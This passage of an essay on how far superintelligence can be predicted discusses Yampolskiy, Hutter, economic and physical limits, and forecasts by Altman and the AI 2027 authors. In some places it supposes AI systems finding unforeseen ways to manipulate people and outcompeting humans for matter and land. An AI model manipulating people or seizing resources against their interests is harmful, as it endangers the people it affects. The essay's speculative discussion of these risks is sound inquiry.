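The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision is smart enough to make it. An engineer could run a second copy of the program on the same inputs and see its decision before the original reaches it. She would have predicted the decision perfectly without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy did the predicting, but then his proof applies only to people without such help.

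It also cannot apply to every decision. A superintelligence that wants to win will block a line of two in noughts and crosses, and in chess it will give checkmate if it can do so in one move. An observer could predict most of its moves and still fail to predict the whole game. If she has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each move, her chance of predicting forty in a row is about 13 per cent.

An unaided person still cannot predict everything a superintelligence will do in the fields where it outperforms her. This follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, and it also holds between people. A patient can't predict every movement her surgeon will make, but she can expect the surgeon to remove her appendix. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that statistical predictions can still be better than chance, and that people can often predict what a system will achieve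 without knowing the steps.

He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion requires the further premise that some of the unpredicted actions are harmful and that the system can take them. An opponent who can only move chess pieces is harmless however well he plays. The premise is far more plausible for a system with internet access, but that depends on what the system can reach and on its goals, which the proof does not address.

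The more worrying possibility in the paper is that a system could win with a strategy that people would not recognise as a winning one even if they saw it in advance. How likely this is depends on the field. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold. They understand human psychology much less well, and new ways of manipulating people have often come as a surprise, so a machine has more room to find unexpected ways of persuading someone than of making gold.

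Yampolskiy also cites a result that makes prediction look more feasible. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. For some rules, the only known way to predict the cells is to run every step. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and found that simpler rules could often predict the blocks, even where no shortcut existed for the individual cells. The result shows that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when its details aren't, but it isn't evidence about superintelligence in particular.

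### Inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of intelligent programs that design ever faster computers to run on. He asks how a singularity would look to outsiders, the ordinary people watching, and to insiders, the programs themselves.

If the insiders think a million times faster than people, an outsider would need about 2,700 years to watch a recording of one day of their activity slowed to human speed. Hutter expects outsiders to study such recordings for a while, falling further behind, until their equipment can't keep up. After that they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as physicists do with a gas. He doubts that they would still recognise what they saw as intelligence.

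The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If all the programs and clocks in their world speed up by the same factor, a day feels as long to them as before, and only the outside world seems to slow down. Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened if neither side experiences one. Vinge agreed in 1998 that people who became superhuman themselves would see a horizon that keeps receding, but he preferred "singularity" because he expected the change to be too large for "horizon".

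Hutter supports his view of the outsiders with information theory. A perfectly compressed file is indistinguishable from random noise, and the insiders have good reasons to compress their data. From outside, their society might therefore look more and more like noise. This argument applies to outsiders who intercept the insiders' data, but not to those who watch what the insiders do. A compressed novel looks like noise on a disk, but it can still be decompressed and printed as a readable book. The insiders also need factories and electricity, which don't look random.

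The coarse properties may matter most. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Outsiders could live near an inward explosion, as they could at a safe distance from a black hole. In an outward explosion, they would compete with the computers for resources and lose. Someone who can predict that the computers will need the land she lives on knows something important about the future, even if she doesn't know what they are computing.

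### What supports a prediction

Whether a prediction survives the arrival of superintelligence depends on what supports it. The table sorts some candidates by their main support.

| Prediction | Main support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No machine signals faster than light | Physics | Relativity holds |
| Energy use does not grow by 3 per cent a year for 2,000 years | Physics | Nothing travels faster than light |
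| Pay for work that machines can do falls towards the cost of the machines | Economics | Employers compete and machines are plentiful |
| Machines spread into space | Goals | At least one capable system can use more matter |
| The world comes to suit the strongest system | Goals | Someone knows its goals, and it has no equal rival |
| This century brings 20,000 years of progress | Growth trend | Progress keeps doubling every decade |
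| Machine intelligence becomes trillions of trillions of times greater than human intelligence | Growth trend | The trend continues, and the scale still means something |

The safest predictions come from physics, and they are mostly about what will not happen. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If this grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach about a third of the Sun's output in a thousand years and the output of some 2.5 trillion Suns in two thousand. But machines that left today at the speed of light could by then have reached only the stars within 2,000 light years, perhaps 100 million of them. No amount of intelligence could close that gap unless relativity is wrong. Like the physical limits on computing, this limit does not help predict the next fifty years.

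Economic reasoning can support more predictions about daily life, but it requires more assumptions. If a machine can do a job for $1 an hour and companies can buy as many machines as they like, a competing employer will not pay a person $20 an hour for identical work. This holds regardless of how the machine works or how clever its designer was, but it assumes that separate employers compete under some system of property. If a single superintelligence controlled everything, as Bostrom thought possible, there would be no market to reason about. Clemmensen's objection to Hanson applies here too.

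In principle, we could predict the most about a superintelligence from its goals, because a capable system tends to achieve them. But these predictions are only as good as our knowledge of those goals, which is currently poor.

Little remains in the last group once superintelligence arrives, because the curves describe human work and the scales reach their upper limits at about that point. Even a correct number would measure only the size of the change and would not describe it. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that AI could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. He may be right, but a merchant in 1700 who was told that something ten times as big as the Renaissance was coming would have had no reason from that to expect railways.

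Trends can still be used to describe the world on the day superintelligence arrives. We can extrapolate them to estimate how many chips will exist by then and how much electricity will be available, which affects how many copies of the system can run in its first year. Forecasts beyond that date also require other reasoning, such as economics. Solar panels, for example, have become very cheap and will probably stay cheap to make, because manufacturers are unlikely to forget how. But if machines use a great deal of energy, demand could raise the price of the finished panels, which we couldn't predict from the price curve alone.

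### How far ahead people claim to see

The people who build these systems tend to be specific about the next year or two and vague after that. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expected systems in 2026 that could reach novel insights and robots in 2027 that could do tasks in the real world. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests he was right about 2026, at least in mathematics. He thought the 2030s would probably be wildly different from any earlier time, but that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

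The forecast about families and lakes may be his safest, because it depends on human nature, which has changed less than any technology. But it also depends on people surviving, and Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues tried to make specific predictions further ahead. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the development of superintelligence month by month. They considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, partly because they expected AI's effects on the world to start compounding in 2027. In their view, the future quickly becomes harder to predict around one event, which puts them somewhere between Hanson and Vinge. METR was not confident about even the next twelve months.

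In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that such restraint would fail, because anyone who held back would let someone else reach superintelligence first. If Hanson is right that the future gets gradually harder to predict, a slower pace would let people see more years ahead. It would not help them see past superintelligence if Vinge is right that nothing beyond that point can be predicted, but they would have more time before they reached it.
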